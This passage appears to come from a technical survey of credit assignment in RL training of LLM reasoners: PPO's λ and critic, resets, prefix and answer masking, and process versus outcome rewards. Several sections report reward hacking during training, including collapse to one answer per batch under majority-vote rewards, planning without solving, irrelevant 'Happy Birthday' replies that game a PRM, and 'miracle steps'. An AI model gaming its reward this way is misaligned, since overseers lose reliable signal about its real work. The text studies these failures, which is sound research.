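Early tokens can still receive credit despite these tiny weights, because credit can also come through the critic's predictions. Suppose 40% of the model's attempts succeed from a point 5,000 tokens before the answer, and the next token starts a good idea that raises this to 70%. With λ = 0 and an exact critic, the token's advantage is 0.7 − 0.4 = +0.3, whatever happens later. With λ = 1, it is 1 − 0.4 = +0.6 in the 70% of cases that succeed and −0.4 in the others, which also averages +0.3. Both settings are right on average, but the λ = 0 estimate has no noise. *TPPO* (Wang, Li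 and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result that when the only reward comes at the end, a token's true advantage is the change it makes in the expected reward.

Now suppose the critic predicts 40% both before and after the good token. With λ = 0 the token gets no credit, and with λ = 0.95 the real reward is too far away to correct the mistake. With λ = 1 the token still gets +0.3 on average, because the critic's prediction is then only a baseline for the reward. Lowering λ makes training less noisy but more dependent on the critic. If the critic is poor, a low λ works much like truncation, since the real reward affects only tokens near the end.

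In ordinary PPO, the critic's training target is $A_t + V(s_t)$, computed with the same λ as the actor's advantages. When λ is below 1, the critic therefore learns its prediction at an early token mainly from its predictions at slightly later tokens, and the real reward takes many updates to affect the early predictions.

### Two faults in PPO's critic

PPO's usual λ of 0.95 comes from work on simulated robots and video games, where rewards arrive throughout an episode and their total is noisy. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) found that this value failed badly on long mathematical reasoning. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and similar sources. Soon after training began, the model's responses became much shorter and its scores fell.

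Yuan and colleagues diagnose two faults. The first comes from initializing the critic from a reward model, as developers often do. The reward model has learned to score only finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones lower scores, so the critic's predictions rise as the text grows, whether or not the text is good. Each rise counts as a positive prediction error, and these errors add up, inflating the advantages of early tokens. They blame this bias for the collapse in length. Their remedy is *value pretraining*, which freezes the actor and trains the critic on the final rewards of the actor's responses before reinforcement learning starts. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, AIME scores were 20.6 with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150.

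The second fault is that the reward decays in the critic's own training targets. *Decoupled GAE* addresses this by setting the critic's λ to 1 while letting the actor keep a lower one. The full method, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), combines this remedy with the one for the first fault.

| Method | Critic pretrained | Critic's λ | Actor's λ | AIME score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | No | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6 |
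| GRPO | No critic | – | – | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO | Yes | 1 | 0.9 | 34.3 |
| VC-PPO | Yes | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3 |
| VC-PPO | Yes | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9 |
| VC-PPO | Yes | 1 | 1.0 | 29.4 |

Some shortening clearly helped. With the critic's λ fixed at 1, every actor setting below 1 beat the full-length setting, and the best beat it by 12.5 points. At λ = 0.95 a token 1,000 tokens from the end gets essentially nothing directly from the real reward, yet the model learned more than when every token received the reward at full weight. (These runs limited responses to about 8,000 tokens. With 16,000, VC-PPO scored 48.8 and GRPO 38.9.)

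The evidence for the second fault is weaker than it looks. Yuan and colleagues also list a run of VC-PPO "without Decoupled-GAE", which scored 29.4 on AIME, exactly the same as the run with the actor's λ at 1.0. The two runs also match on the chance of solving a problem within 32 attempts (66.7%) and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (46.9%). They differ only on programming problems from Codeforces (9.9% and 8.4%). "Without Decoupled-GAE" therefore seems to mean a λ of 1 for both actor and critic, not 0.95 for both as in plain PPO. If so, the run shows how much raising the actor's λ hurts performance, but not what reward decay does to a critic that started out well calibrated.

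The AIME scores also don't show how the early tokens improved. The critic may have given them accurate credit, or updates from tokens near the end may have changed the early ones through the shared weights, as happens in image models.

### A horizon that grows with the response

A fixed λ covers most of a short response but only the tail of a long one. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, from the same company, therefore let it depend on the number of tokens $l$:

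$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,l}.$$

The weights in GAE add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$, a rough measure of the horizon. This formula sets the horizon to 5% of the response length, so $\lambda$ is the usual 0.95 for a response of 400 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. When a fraction $f$ of the response remains, the reward's direct weight is about $e^{-20f}$, whatever the length. That is 0.37 with 5% remaining, 0.007 with 25% remaining and about two billionths at the first token. Early tokens in a long response therefore depend on the critic almost as much as before, although each prediction error now reaches much further back.

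On the 2024 AIME, the full method scored 60 with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 5 for plain PPO and 50 for DAPO, a strong method without a critic. Removing the adaptive λ lowered the score to 45, removing the critic's pretraining lowered it to 11, and removing decoupled GAE lowered it to 33. Yue and colleagues attribute the last drop to the reward decaying exponentially as it propagates back, which implies a critic λ below 1. This is better evidence for the second fault than the corresponding VC-PPO result, though they do not report the λ they used in the run without decoupled GAE.

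### Does the critic know which steps helped?

These results make sense if the critic's predictions rise after good steps and fall after bad ones. To test this, Wang, Li and colleagues stopped responses to 64 problems at nine points, from 10% to 90% of each response's length, and had the model finish each response 128 times from every point. The share of correct finishes estimates the true value at that point, so the change from one point to the next shows whether the text in between helped.

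A standard PPO critic predicted the direction of these changes correctly 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, no better than guessing. In one response, the model correctly reached $\sin^2 x = 0$ but then wrongly gave $x = 0$ as the only solution. After this mistake, the chance of success fell by 0.99, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.04.

Their alternative uses a consequence of Bayes' rule. Write the value as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Each token then multiplies the odds by a ratio, namely how often the model would write that token on the way to a success compared with on the way to a failure. If a token is three times as common on the way to success, even odds become 3 to 1 and the value rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

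$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})} = \log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)} + \log\frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{failure})}.$$

Their critic therefore predicts an increment for each token and adds the increments up to get each value, whereas an ordinary critic predicts each value separately. Both train on the same final rewards, but theirs adjusts each increment using the errors in all the values after it.

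With the actor held fixed, the new critic was only slightly better at judging direction: it was right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard critic trained with the same loss. During full training the gap grew to between 4 and 7 points, partly because the standard critic got worse. Even so, average accuracy on seven mathematics tests rose from 34.6% to 41.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 37.5% to 45.9% for an 8-billion-parameter one. GRPO reached 35.4% and 38.5%, respectively. Those runs used λ = 1, where the critic only sets a baseline, so its value estimates mattered more than its accuracy in judging single steps. In a smaller comparison, the new critic also beat the standard one with an actor λ of 0.95 and with an actor λ of 0 applied to whole segments of text.

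A low λ should be harmful when the critic is at chance level, yet it helped in VC-PPO. VC-PPO used a different critic, which belonged to a 32-billion-parameter model and had been pretrained, and nobody measured its accuracy in the same way. The benefit of a short horizon also did not carry over fully to the tests by Wang and colleagues, where a version of VAPO with the adaptive λ did worse than plain PPO at λ = 1 on the smaller model (32.0%) and no better on the larger one (37.6%).

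### Updates that never see the final reward

With an accurate enough critic, training could stop generating a response before it ends. Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Critic More*, do this on olympiad proof problems. They cut a previously generated response at a random point, have the model write several continuations of up to 10,000 tokens, and use the critic to score the response so far at the end of each one. The advantage of continuation $i$ is its score $v_i$ minus the group's average. This is GAE with λ = 0, except that each "step" is a chunk of up to 10,000 tokens. The tokens before the cut receive no update, but because the cuts are random, updates reach all parts of responses over the course of training.

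The program has several safeguards against errors in the critic's scores. It uses the critic's scores on a problem only after they have come close to the real results, and until then it runs continuations to the end. It gives the critic a correct solution if the model has ever found one. Even on problems that have passed the check, it runs a quarter of the groups to the end to keep measuring the critic's error.

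The 4-billion-parameter model passed GRPO's best score of 18.5% with 2.5 times less computation for generating text, and went on to reach 20.6%. The saving came partly from shorter generation and partly from needing 90 updates rather than GRPO's 120. Progress stalled earlier without the accuracy check or with chunks of 2,000 tokens. Longer chunks are probably easier for the critic to evaluate, because 10,000 tokens of proof can change the chance of success far more visibly than a single token can. The method still needs the final reward, but that reward affects most of the training through the critic.

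### Uniform credit in GRPO

GRPO gives every token in a response equal credit, which Wen and colleagues describe as corresponding to GAE with λ = 1 and a single baseline, the group's average score, for the whole response. This truncates nothing, but it doesn't distinguish decisive tokens from irrelevant ones.

GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, which makes the credit noisy rather than systematically wrong. An irrelevant phrase appears in both correct and incorrect answers, so its updates cancel over enough samples, but not within any one group. If a long proof fails because of a slip in its last line, GRPO also discourages all the sound reasoning before it. Longer responses contain more of these wrongly credited tokens to average out.

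GRPO's treatment of response length also affects how much credit each token gets. The original method averages the loss within each response first, so a token in a 10,000-token response counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token response. Yue and colleagues instead average over all tokens in the batch, and their score fell from 60 to 53 when they returned to the original method.

### Freezing the beginning and training the rest

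A *reset* assigns credit more precisely without a critic. The program returns to an intermediate point in a response, has the model continue from there several times, and trains it only on the new text. Because all the continuations share the same beginning, any difference in their rewards must come from the new text.

*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of choosing where to restart a failed response. For both, the model divides the response into separate thoughts. Random-reset policy optimization picks a thought at random. In self-reset policy optimization (SRPO), the model reads the failed response, identifies the first thought that went wrong, and restarts just before it.

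Their theory explains why the choice of reset points should matter. Let $p$ be the share of visited points that are improvable, meaning that some other choice there would have been clearly better. When $p$ is small, random resets draw most of their samples at other points. An ideal procedure that resets only to improvable points needs $p^2$ times as many samples for its guarantee as random resets do, and it guarantees about $1/(2p)$ times the gain per round. If one point in ten is improvable, the ideal procedure needs a hundredth of the samples and guarantees about five times the gain.

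The experiments used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, with eight responses per problem for each method. Random resets did about as well as GRPO. SRPO had the best score on 7 of 10 tests with Qwen and 6 of 10 with OLMo, although the results of some methods varied widely between their three runs. On programming problems, SRPO reached the same pass rates as GRPO two to three times as fast. The model often misjudged where its mistakes began. Only about half of its resets came before the first error, as identified by a stronger model. When the reset came before the error, at least one of four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of cases, compared with 16.3% when the frozen beginning already contained the error.

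The reset therefore had to come at a useful place, and it was not enough to know that the difference arose after it. However, these runs provide little evidence about what happens to an untrained beginning, because half of each batch consisted of ordinary responses that Samanta and colleagues trained from the first token.

In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test on problems so hard that the model almost never solved them in 512 attempts. When every attempt fails, the scores in a group are equal and GRPO-style methods get no signal. For each problem, they sampled from the model until it produced one correct solution. They then trained the model to complete that solution from its opening part, with the gradient masked on the opening. Accuracy stayed near zero for short openings and jumped once the opening included the key idea.

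Their main method, PrefixRL, trains on both the original problems and the shortened tasks. It reached the same training reward as the strongest alternative with half the computation, including the computation used to find the solutions. When they trained on the shortened tasks alone, the model still improved substantially on the original problems, where it had to write the opening itself. They call this *back-generalization* and attribute it to shared parameters, because the training changed the model's token probabilities at points it had never trained on. The effect took longer to appear when the supplied openings were very long.

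When an opening contained a poor strategy, training could still lead the model to reject it and find a better one, so the model didn't simply memorize the openings it was given. In a related test, the model was trained on one problem with the solution to a second problem in the prompt. This improved its performance on the second problem more than ordinary training on the first problem did.

This is the clearest case in language models of the carry-over seen with DRaFT, in which late updates improved early behaviour. Here the improvement was measured by success on whole problems, whereas Clark and colleagues had only judged images by eye. The carry-over is not guaranteed elsewhere. Setlur and colleagues prove that PrefixRL has the same best solutions as ordinary training, but the proof requires correct openings that some model of the same kind could reproduce, and it covers only the objective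 that includes the original problems. Training on the endings alone could in principle produce a model that is excellent at finishing solutions but unable to start them.

### Training only the beginning

Other methods, like PS-PPO, train on the beginning of a response and mask the end. Masking doesn't change the credit for the earlier tokens, because the program can still finish the response and use its final reward.

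A bad start can be hard to undo. In *Well Begun, Half Done*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took correct and incorrect responses to the same problems, kept the first 15% of each, and had the model continue from there eight times. Compared with starting from scratch, accuracy rose by up to 20.2 points after openings from correct responses and fell by up to 27.5 points after openings from incorrect ones. Adding "wait" or "however" to a bad opening, to prompt the model to reconsider, recovered at most 9.2 points. The expected final reward, which a critic is trained to estimate, therefore already differs widely between openings after 15% of the text.

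Their training method initially trains on only the first 15% of each response's tokens, and raises this in steps to 35% whenever accuracy on held-out problems stops improving. To score an opening more reliably, the program finishes it eight more times and counts the correct answers among all nine. An opening that led to seven correct answers ranks above one that led to three, even if both original responses were correct. On five tests with Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the method trained on about 26% of the tokens and reached average accuracies up to 14.6 points higher than the methods it was compared with. The gain may come from training on fewer tokens, from the better estimate of each opening's value, which the other methods lacked, or from both.

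The responses also became up to 18% shorter. Since at least 65% of each response had received no update, the untrained part must have changed in length. The model may now behave differently late in a response, or better openings may lead to shorter solutions even though the model would continue any given opening as before. Comparing how the original and trained models continue identical openings would separate the two explanations.

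*BPPO* (2026) similarly restricts updates to the first $n$ tokens of one correct and one incorrect response per problem. This is partly to avoid reinforcing needless checking at the end of a correct response, which uniform credit would reinforce along with the rest of the response.

For coding agents, *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) reports that most of the model's uncertainty lies in the early steps, since the work already done limits the sensible options later. Its method trains on the opening part of each trajectory, which a judge scores against a rubric. An agent trained this way solved 57.8% of validation tasks, 3.5 points more than one trained on full trajectories, and used about half as many training tokens. Training on the opening part with the final test result as the reward worked less well because that result also depends on later actions, so a final reward can be a poor guide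 to the early steps even when it reaches them in full.

### Masking the final answer

The opposite extreme is to leave out only a handful of tokens at the end. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied training without known correct answers. The model answers each question several times, and a response earns more reward when more of the others reach the same answer. The easiest way to earn this reward is to give every question the same answer. Training with majority votes eventually produced models that gave one answer to whole batches of different problems.

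The paper's method, outcome-masked GRPO, still computes the reward from the answers but removes the answer tokens from the policy-gradient loss, so the model can raise its reward only through the reasoning before them. Training stayed stable, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 43.3% on nine tests, compared with 41.4% for the best checkpoint of majority voting and 43.9% for training with the correct answers. Training collapsed again when the mask was removed and the rest of the method was kept. With a partial mask, training was stable when the answer tokens received a quarter of their usual update, declined gradually at half, and collapsed rapidly at three quarters.

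Ye and colleagues also measured how far the model's token probabilities had moved from those of the original model, separately for answers and reasoning. Under majority voting, the probabilities shifted sharply for answer tokens and much less for reasoning tokens. With the mask, which left out the answer tokens, their probabilities hardly changed.

The untrained part barely changed here, whereas it changed a great deal in the experiments by Setlur and colleagues. This is probably because the final answer mostly copies a result already in the reasoning. The original model gives that copy a high probability, so updates to other tokens can do little to change it. The training objective also penalizes departures from the original model, and the mask does not remove that penalty, so it may have helped keep the answer tokens from changing.

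## Comparative trials: rewarding the final answer or each step

A process reward scores each step, so early steps receive credit without relying on a signal from the final answer. If truncation does harm by leaving early steps without a signal, process rewards could fix it. Trials that compare outcome and process rewards only partly test this, because a step score usually differs from a final-answer score in what it measures as well as when it arrives.

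### How a process reward is made

Step scores usually come from a *process reward model* (PRM), which predicts whether the latest step is correct from the problem and the steps so far. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) predicts whether the final answer is correct. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) gives these definitions and notes that an ORM's labels come from comparing answers with a key, while step labels are much harder to get.

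One source of step labels is human annotation. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked annotators to find the first major mistake in each solution, meaning a step that states something false or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and all later steps counted as incorrect. After cleaning, the dataset had 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

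A cheaper method is to sample several continuations from each step and score the step by the share that reach the right answer, the same measure that Wang, Li and colleagues used to check PPO's critic. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) sampled 15 solutions per problem and eight continuations per step, following a method called Math-Shepherd. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) also used eight continuations in its sampling baseline. Eight continuations give a noisy estimate. When the true chance of success is 50%, the standard error is 18 percentage points for one step's score and 25 points for the difference between two neighbouring steps. A PRM trained on many such labels averages out some of this noise. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, found that it is better to use a small sampling budget for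 more solutions and a large one for more continuations per step. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes tree search as the most effective way to organise the sampling.

A model trained only on final-answer labels can also learn to score individual steps. Uesato and colleagues trained their ORM to predict, after every step, whether the whole solution would reach the right answer. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the kind of label it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer internally, and warn that this may be specific to mathematics.

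Reinforcement learning can use step scores in several ways. *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling* (2025) uses PPO with a reward at the end of each step. Other methods generate many candidates for the next step and keep the best, or average the step scores into one number for the whole response. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses a process reward model only to discard training responses whose answers and reasoning differ in quality.

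### Credit in a ten-step solution

Suppose step 3 of a ten-step solution concludes that $x = -5$ when the correct value is 5, and the other nine steps are correct. The question asks for $|x|$, so the final answer is still right. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives this sign error as an example of an error that does not affect the answer.

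Suppose a correct step scores +1 and a wrong one −1. Half of the model's answers to this problem are correct, so GRPO gives every token of this correct answer an advantage of +1. The chance of a correct answer starts at 50%. Step 1 raises it by 10 percentage points, step 2 (which finds the right equation) by 30, and step 10 by the last 10.

| Step | Uniform outcome credit | Own score, no look-ahead | Sum of own and later scores | Weakest step | Change in chance of success |
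|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +8 | −1 | +0.1 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | +7 | −1 | +0.3 |
| 3 (wrong) | +1 | −1 | +6 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | +1 | +1 | +7 | 0 | 0 |
| 5–9 | +1 | +1 | +6 to +2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +0.1 |

Uniform credit reinforces the error as strongly as every other step. Scoring each step alone singles out the error, but treats the decisive step 2 as no better than step 4. Summing the scores gives step 3, the wrong step, +6, which is more than the correct step 10 receives, only because more steps follow it. Subtracting a good baseline would correct that. If most solutions are flawless, the expected sum from step 3 onwards is +8, so step 3 ends up with −2. But steps 1 and 2 also end up with −2, because the error came after them. The last column gives the error no penalty, because the error did not change the chance of a right answer.

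By some counts, wrong steps are common in responses with correct answers. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that 18.2% of the steps in such responses were wrong, and that 49.9% of the steps in those with incorrect answers were right.

### The first direct comparison

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first direct comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For the process-based starting point, they fine-tuned the model to imitate human solutions step by step. The outcome-based starting point had five worked examples in its prompt and was then trained only on whether its final answers were correct.

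All the reinforcement learning used *expert iteration*, in which the model generates many solutions, the program selects some, and the model trains on those before the next round. At test time the model wrote 96 solutions, and the program chose one by majority vote or with a reward model. For each model, annotators then looked for reasoning errors in 200 solutions that had correct answers.

| Training | Selection at test time | Wrong final answers | Reasoning errors among correct answers |
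|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final-answer rewards | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Final-answer rewards | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then final-answer rewards | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Human solutions, then ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

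The first two rows show the paper's main result. Final-answer training nearly matched imitation in accuracy with labels of one to four tokens per problem instead of hundreds, but its correct answers contained more faulty reasoning. In one correct answer, the model multiplied by two because "there are 2 days in a day".

The last three rows are a better test of the reward itself, because all three models began with human solutions. Their rates of reasoning errors are nearly the same, and the differences are smaller than the effect of annotator disagreement. The 3.8% rate becomes 0.5% if both annotators must see an error and 7.1% if one is enough. Much of the benefit for reasoning therefore seems to come from the human solutions rather than from rewarding steps during reinforcement learning.

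Training on PRM scores also gave no step credit for what it made possible later, because the program generated 96 candidates at each step and kept the one with the highest score. When each model wrote a single answer without sampling, 34.4% of answers were wrong after this training, compared with 35.0% after final-answer training and 31.2% after training on whole solutions chosen by the ORM. The short horizon may explain why training on PRM scores did worse than training on the ORM's choices, but the PRM also had little human data to learn from and started from the ORM's weights.

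### Choosing among finished solutions

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed and tested how well reward models could choose among its outputs. Their study is often cited as evidence for process rewards, but it did not use reinforcement learning. Their process reward model (PRM), built on GPT-4, scored a solution by multiplying its predicted probabilities that each step was correct, so ten steps at 95% each would score about 0.60. Choosing the highest-scoring solution solved 78.2% of a 500-problem subset of MATH, a set of competition problems. The PRM's lead over the outcome reward model (ORM) widened as the number of candidates grew.

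The two reward models were trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues also trained small ones on identical solutions, which the large PRM labelled in place of human annotators. The small models trained on step labels performed better at every amount of data. On 234 recent science and mathematics exam questions, the large PRM chose a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting.

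This result may not hold during training. A fixed model's solutions do not change in response to the scores, so a flaw in the PRM matters only when a solution happens to exploit it. Reinforcement learning makes such solutions increasingly common.

### Gaming the sum, and crediting the weakest step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on Lightman and colleagues' human labels and used it to fine-tune Qwen models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. When they credited each step with the sum of its own score and all later scores, training collapsed at update 25. By update 80, the average score on five tests had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before fine-tuning.

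For example, in one response with a wrong answer, the first three steps planned the solution and the other six carried it out. The PRM scored the plan highly, so the planning steps received totals of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82. The first solution step also scored well, at about +0.9, but the errors after it reduced its total to −0.17. Training therefore made planning more likely and solving less likely, and the model learned to plan without solving anything.

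Cheng and colleagues' remedy is to credit the weakest step. If step $w$ has the lowest score in a response of $n$ steps, the credit for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w, \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

In practice they multiply each score by a weight and then sum as usual:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}\; r_i.$$

With their setting of $\tau = 0.1$, step 3 gets nearly all the weight in the ten-step example, which gives the credits in the "weakest step" column. Adding steps that score well can raise a sum but not a minimum. In the response above, spreading the weights more evenly ($\tau = 1$) made every step less likely, with the largest drop at the first wrong step.

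The remedy only delayed the gaming. By update 270, the model trained on step scores alone had begun to write irrelevant replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The PRM scores a step from the text up to that point, which does not show that no solution will follow. An unsuitable baseline caused another failure. Each extra step lowered the response's reward, so the model put everything into one enormous step. Adding final-answer rewards for a tenth of the problems kept training stable.

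Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, apply the same principle to training the PRM itself, using only final answers as labels. Their model predicts the probability $p_t$ that the solution contains an error by step $t$, then combines the predictions into one for the whole solution:

$$\hat p = \sum_t w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t \propto e^{p_t/\alpha}.$$

If the predictions for three steps are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, a plain average is 0.37, but this formula gives 0.90 at α = 0.1. One step with a high prediction can therefore account for a wrong answer. Using only the largest prediction failed because the model then made meaningful predictions only at the last step. The method beat other outcome-trained PRMs at finding errors and choosing among samples, but Jia and colleagues did not test it as a training reward in those experiments. It also assumes that a right answer means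 flawless steps, so the PRM would learn from the ten-step example that step 3 was fine.

### Accuracy in head-to-head trials

Cheng and colleagues compared three rewards on each of three models, using weakest-step credit whenever the reward included a process reward model (PRM). The mixed reward scored the steps on every problem and also checked the final answer on about 800 of them. The figures are average accuracies on five tests, from each run's best saved version.

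| Model | Before | Final answers only | Step scores only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Rewarding step scores alone worked about as well as rewarding final answers alone, and the versions with step scores needed only about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. The mixed reward was best on all three models, but its largest lead, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, depends mostly on one test, AMC23, where it scored 82.5 and the other two rewards each scored 60.0. On the other four tests, the three rewards' averages for that model are within 0.7 points of each other.

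*Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, less favourable trial. It compared GRPO with Cheng and colleagues' method and with a version of GRPO that uses PRM scores to adjust each token's advantage. The trial used a different PRM and three random seeds, and took the best result from each run.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO adjusted by a PRM | Weakest-step credit | Chen and colleagues' method |
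|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 49.6 | 48.2 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.7 | 25.1 | 22.5 | 26.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.4 | 41.2 | 37.4 | 46.9 |

On the largest model, both PRM methods did much worse than rewarding final answers alone. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the PRM staying fixed while the model's writing changes, which makes the PRM's scores less accurate as training goes on. They did not isolate that cause, and a PRM updated during training might do better.

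Their own method needs no step labels. It compares the network's internal activations in correct and incorrect responses to the same problem, and enlarges the updates where the two differ most. The final answer still determines the direction of every update. This suggests that finer credit assignment can help without a separate judge of the steps, although the gain over GRPO was only about 1.5 points.

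The largest reported advantage for process rewards comes from the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained it on GSM8K. It reached 63.7% when they rewarded the share of steps that matched the reference solution, and 53.8% when they rewarded only the answer. When they combined the two rewards, it reached 61.1% with 90% of the weight on the steps and 49.3% with 10%, which is lower than with the answer-only reward.

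Palandye and colleagues averaged the step scores into one number for the whole response, so this was not really a test of a shorter horizon. The process reward probably helped because the share of correct steps can differ among the five attempts at a problem even when all of them fail.

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying to reward each step, using several ways of dividing responses into steps and scores from language-model judges, rule-based matching and the model's uncertainty. None of these methods gave a useful signal on any of three model sizes or either of two datasets, and the plausible ones were specific to one task.

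### Whether the reasoning improved

Higher accuracy need not mean better reasoning. Palandye and colleagues checked the logic of responses to 45 problems and found that 56% were valid before training, 40% after training on answers alone, and 22% after training on steps alone. The paper's summary nevertheless describes the step-trained reasoning as more valid. The two trained models differed by only eight responses, which could be chance, but the step-trained model also often contradicted itself, and its responses differed more in length from the reference solutions. Training on a mixture of both rewards, with 90% of the weight on steps, produced the highest share of valid responses, at 60%.

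Mang and colleagues found a much clearer improvement. They studied *miracle steps*, where a response suddenly states the right answer after reasoning that makes no progress towards it. Their evidence suggests the model partly remembers these answers. When they made it answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for other correct answers with faulty reasoning. A final-answer reward reinforces this shortcut as much as it reinforces a valid derivation.

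Mang and colleagues instead have Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each problem, which a smaller model uses to score the whole response from 0 to 10. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO, once with this reward and once with final answers only, and tested it on the 2024 AIME. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the rubric reward raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 57.9% to 83.9%, and the share with at least one correct answer and sound reasoning from 26.7% to 62.6%. Across their tests, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Harmless errors like the one in the ten-step example rose from 67 to 118, which they attribute to longer and more detailed solutions.

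The reasoning improved here when the reward measured something different, although it was still a single score for the whole response and no closer to the early steps. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain may come from Gemini's ability rather than the rubrics. Gemini also judged the results, although human checks found no bias towards the rubric-trained model.

The gain from rewarding each step depends on how often models reach right answers by bad reasoning, and researchers disagree about how often that happens. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found it extremely rare on MATH-500 and attributes this to the large number of possible answers. It was frequent when models judged which of two responses was better, where a guess is right half the time. Some of the disagreement is about definitions, since a solution can contain a wrong step and still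 be broadly valid. Studies also use different problems. Mang and colleagues tested leading models of 2025 on 32 problems chosen because a smaller model had solved them only by faulty reasoning, and between 14% and 48% of the leading models' correct answers also relied on unsound reasoning.

### How far ahead a step score looks

A process reward solves part of the truncation problem by giving every step a signal, but whether that signal reflects the step's later effects depends on its source. For example, two valid ways to start a proof might lead to success 70% and 10% of the time. A correctness label gives both +1, so training that credits each step only with its own label won't favour the better start. Adding up later labels would distinguish them, because the poor start leads to more errors, but it would also bring back the long horizon and the opportunities for gaming. An estimate of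 eventual success distinguishes the two starts immediately.

Human labels can fall in between. Uesato and colleagues' annotators needed some foresight, because they marked a step as a mistake if it made the solution unreachable. But they would have accepted an unpromising start from which the solution could still be reached.

Researchers disagree about whether this foresight is desirable. Jia and colleagues want to locate errors, and they criticise scores from sampled continuations for reflecting what happens after a step rather than whether the step is correct. Setlur and colleagues want to raise accuracy, and they argue that a training reward should measure later success because a model may need trivial or even incorrect steps on the way to an answer.

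Setlur and colleagues reward *progress*, the change that a step makes in the chance of success. Their process reward comes from a *prover*, a model or procedure that finishes the solution from each point. Let $Q^\pi$ be the chance that the model in training succeeds after a step, and let $A^\mu$ be the change in the prover's chance. The update then gives each step a reward of

$$Q^{\pi} + \alpha A^{\mu},$$

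where α sets the weight of the prover.

They show that the prover must differ from the model. If the two are the same, $A^\mu$ is $Q^\pi - V^\pi$, where $V^\pi$ is the chance of success before the step, and the reward becomes $(1+\alpha)Q^\pi - \alpha V^\pi$. The second term does not depend on the step the model takes, so it has no effect on the average update, leaving a larger version of the ordinary outcome gradient. An accurate process reward computed from the model's own continuations therefore pushes the model, on average, in the same direction as the final reward. It can reduce noise, as a critic does, but it adds no new information about which steps are worth taking.

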